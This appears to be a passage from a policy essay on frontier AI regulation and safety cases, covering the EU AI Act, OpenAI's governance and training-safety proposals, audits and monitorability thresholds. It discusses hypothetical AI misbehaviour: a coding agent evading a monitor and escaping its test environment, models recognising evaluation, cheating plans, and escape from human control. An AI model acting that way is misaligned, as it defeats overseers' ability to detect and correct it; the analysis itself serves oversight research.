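Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 measures in February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, including duties to assess risks, monitor models after release and report incidents. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. None of the 15 measures would require developers to explain how their models work.

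The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before putting such a model on the market, so the Commission's power is more like recalling a medicine than licensing one. The law requires test results and a plan for managing risks, but it does not require anyone to understand how the model works internally.

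California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is mainly about disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with both laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal safety practices go beyond current legal requirements. This is encouraging only while those practices remain in place, because a company can relax its own rules without legislative approval.

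Some proposed laws would add independent audits. An auditor, or an embedded evaluator, can check that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. This would make the results more trustworthy, but a company could still pass an audit with poor tests, and the auditor might understand the model no better than the company does.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and promises that OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. Basing the rules on capability makes sense, since a model that can do little harm needs less scrutiny. But someone has to measure the capability first, and a poor test could place a dangerous model under the lighter rules.

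### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. The developer starts with the claim it wants to establish, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI, and estimated that a full one could be hundreds of pages long. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably not achievable, so a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

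For example, suppose a company claims that a coding agent will almost never do serious damage. It has evidence that the agent attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 100, that a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, and that the agent can get past the barriers around its test environment in 1 attempt out of 10. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of damage per task is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

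or 1 in 10,000. But if the attempts that fool the monitor are the same ones that get past the barriers, perhaps because both take the same skill, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Measuring each safeguard separately would not reveal which figure is right. The company would have to test the two together or understand why each one fails.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

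The guidelines would make developers check for several known problems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level of recognition at which work must stop. They should also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. The guidelines apply only to this type of training, not to use inside the company or release to the public.

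The rules for reviewing a safety case are stricter than the rules for what it must contain. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 卜 explains that another employee must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. These rules would help when staff notice warning signs that their leaders miss, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and share its interest in finishing the run.

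The guidelines require something close to knowledge of the mechanism only after a serious incident. Researchers must then look for the root cause with targeted experiments, such as removing a suspected cause to see whether the behaviour disappears, and OpenAI must publish the findings. Before an incident, good test results and working safeguards are enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would suffice but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

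By November OpenAI had extended the approach to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The stages are quite similar to the phases of a drug trial, and the main difference is that the company reviews itself. The post says that OpenAI's safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board "may" take part in these decisions, which does not commit them to reviewing every one.

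OpenAI evaluates monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. This is a modest form of understanding, because a monitor can detect a plan to cheat and stop the model even if no one knows how the network produced the plan. But monitorability depends on the model continuing to write down its plans, and Pachocki has said that this is becoming less reliable.

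Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that shared safety standards should cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the caps rising as safety methods improve. OpenAI argues for limits on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold, and the test for the first threshold would centre on monitorability.

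On paper this is the strictest condition, because a model could do well on every other test and still have to wait for release until people could better understand what it was doing. But OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, so a model that improved only at reasoning could become much harder to understand without reaching the next threshold. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.
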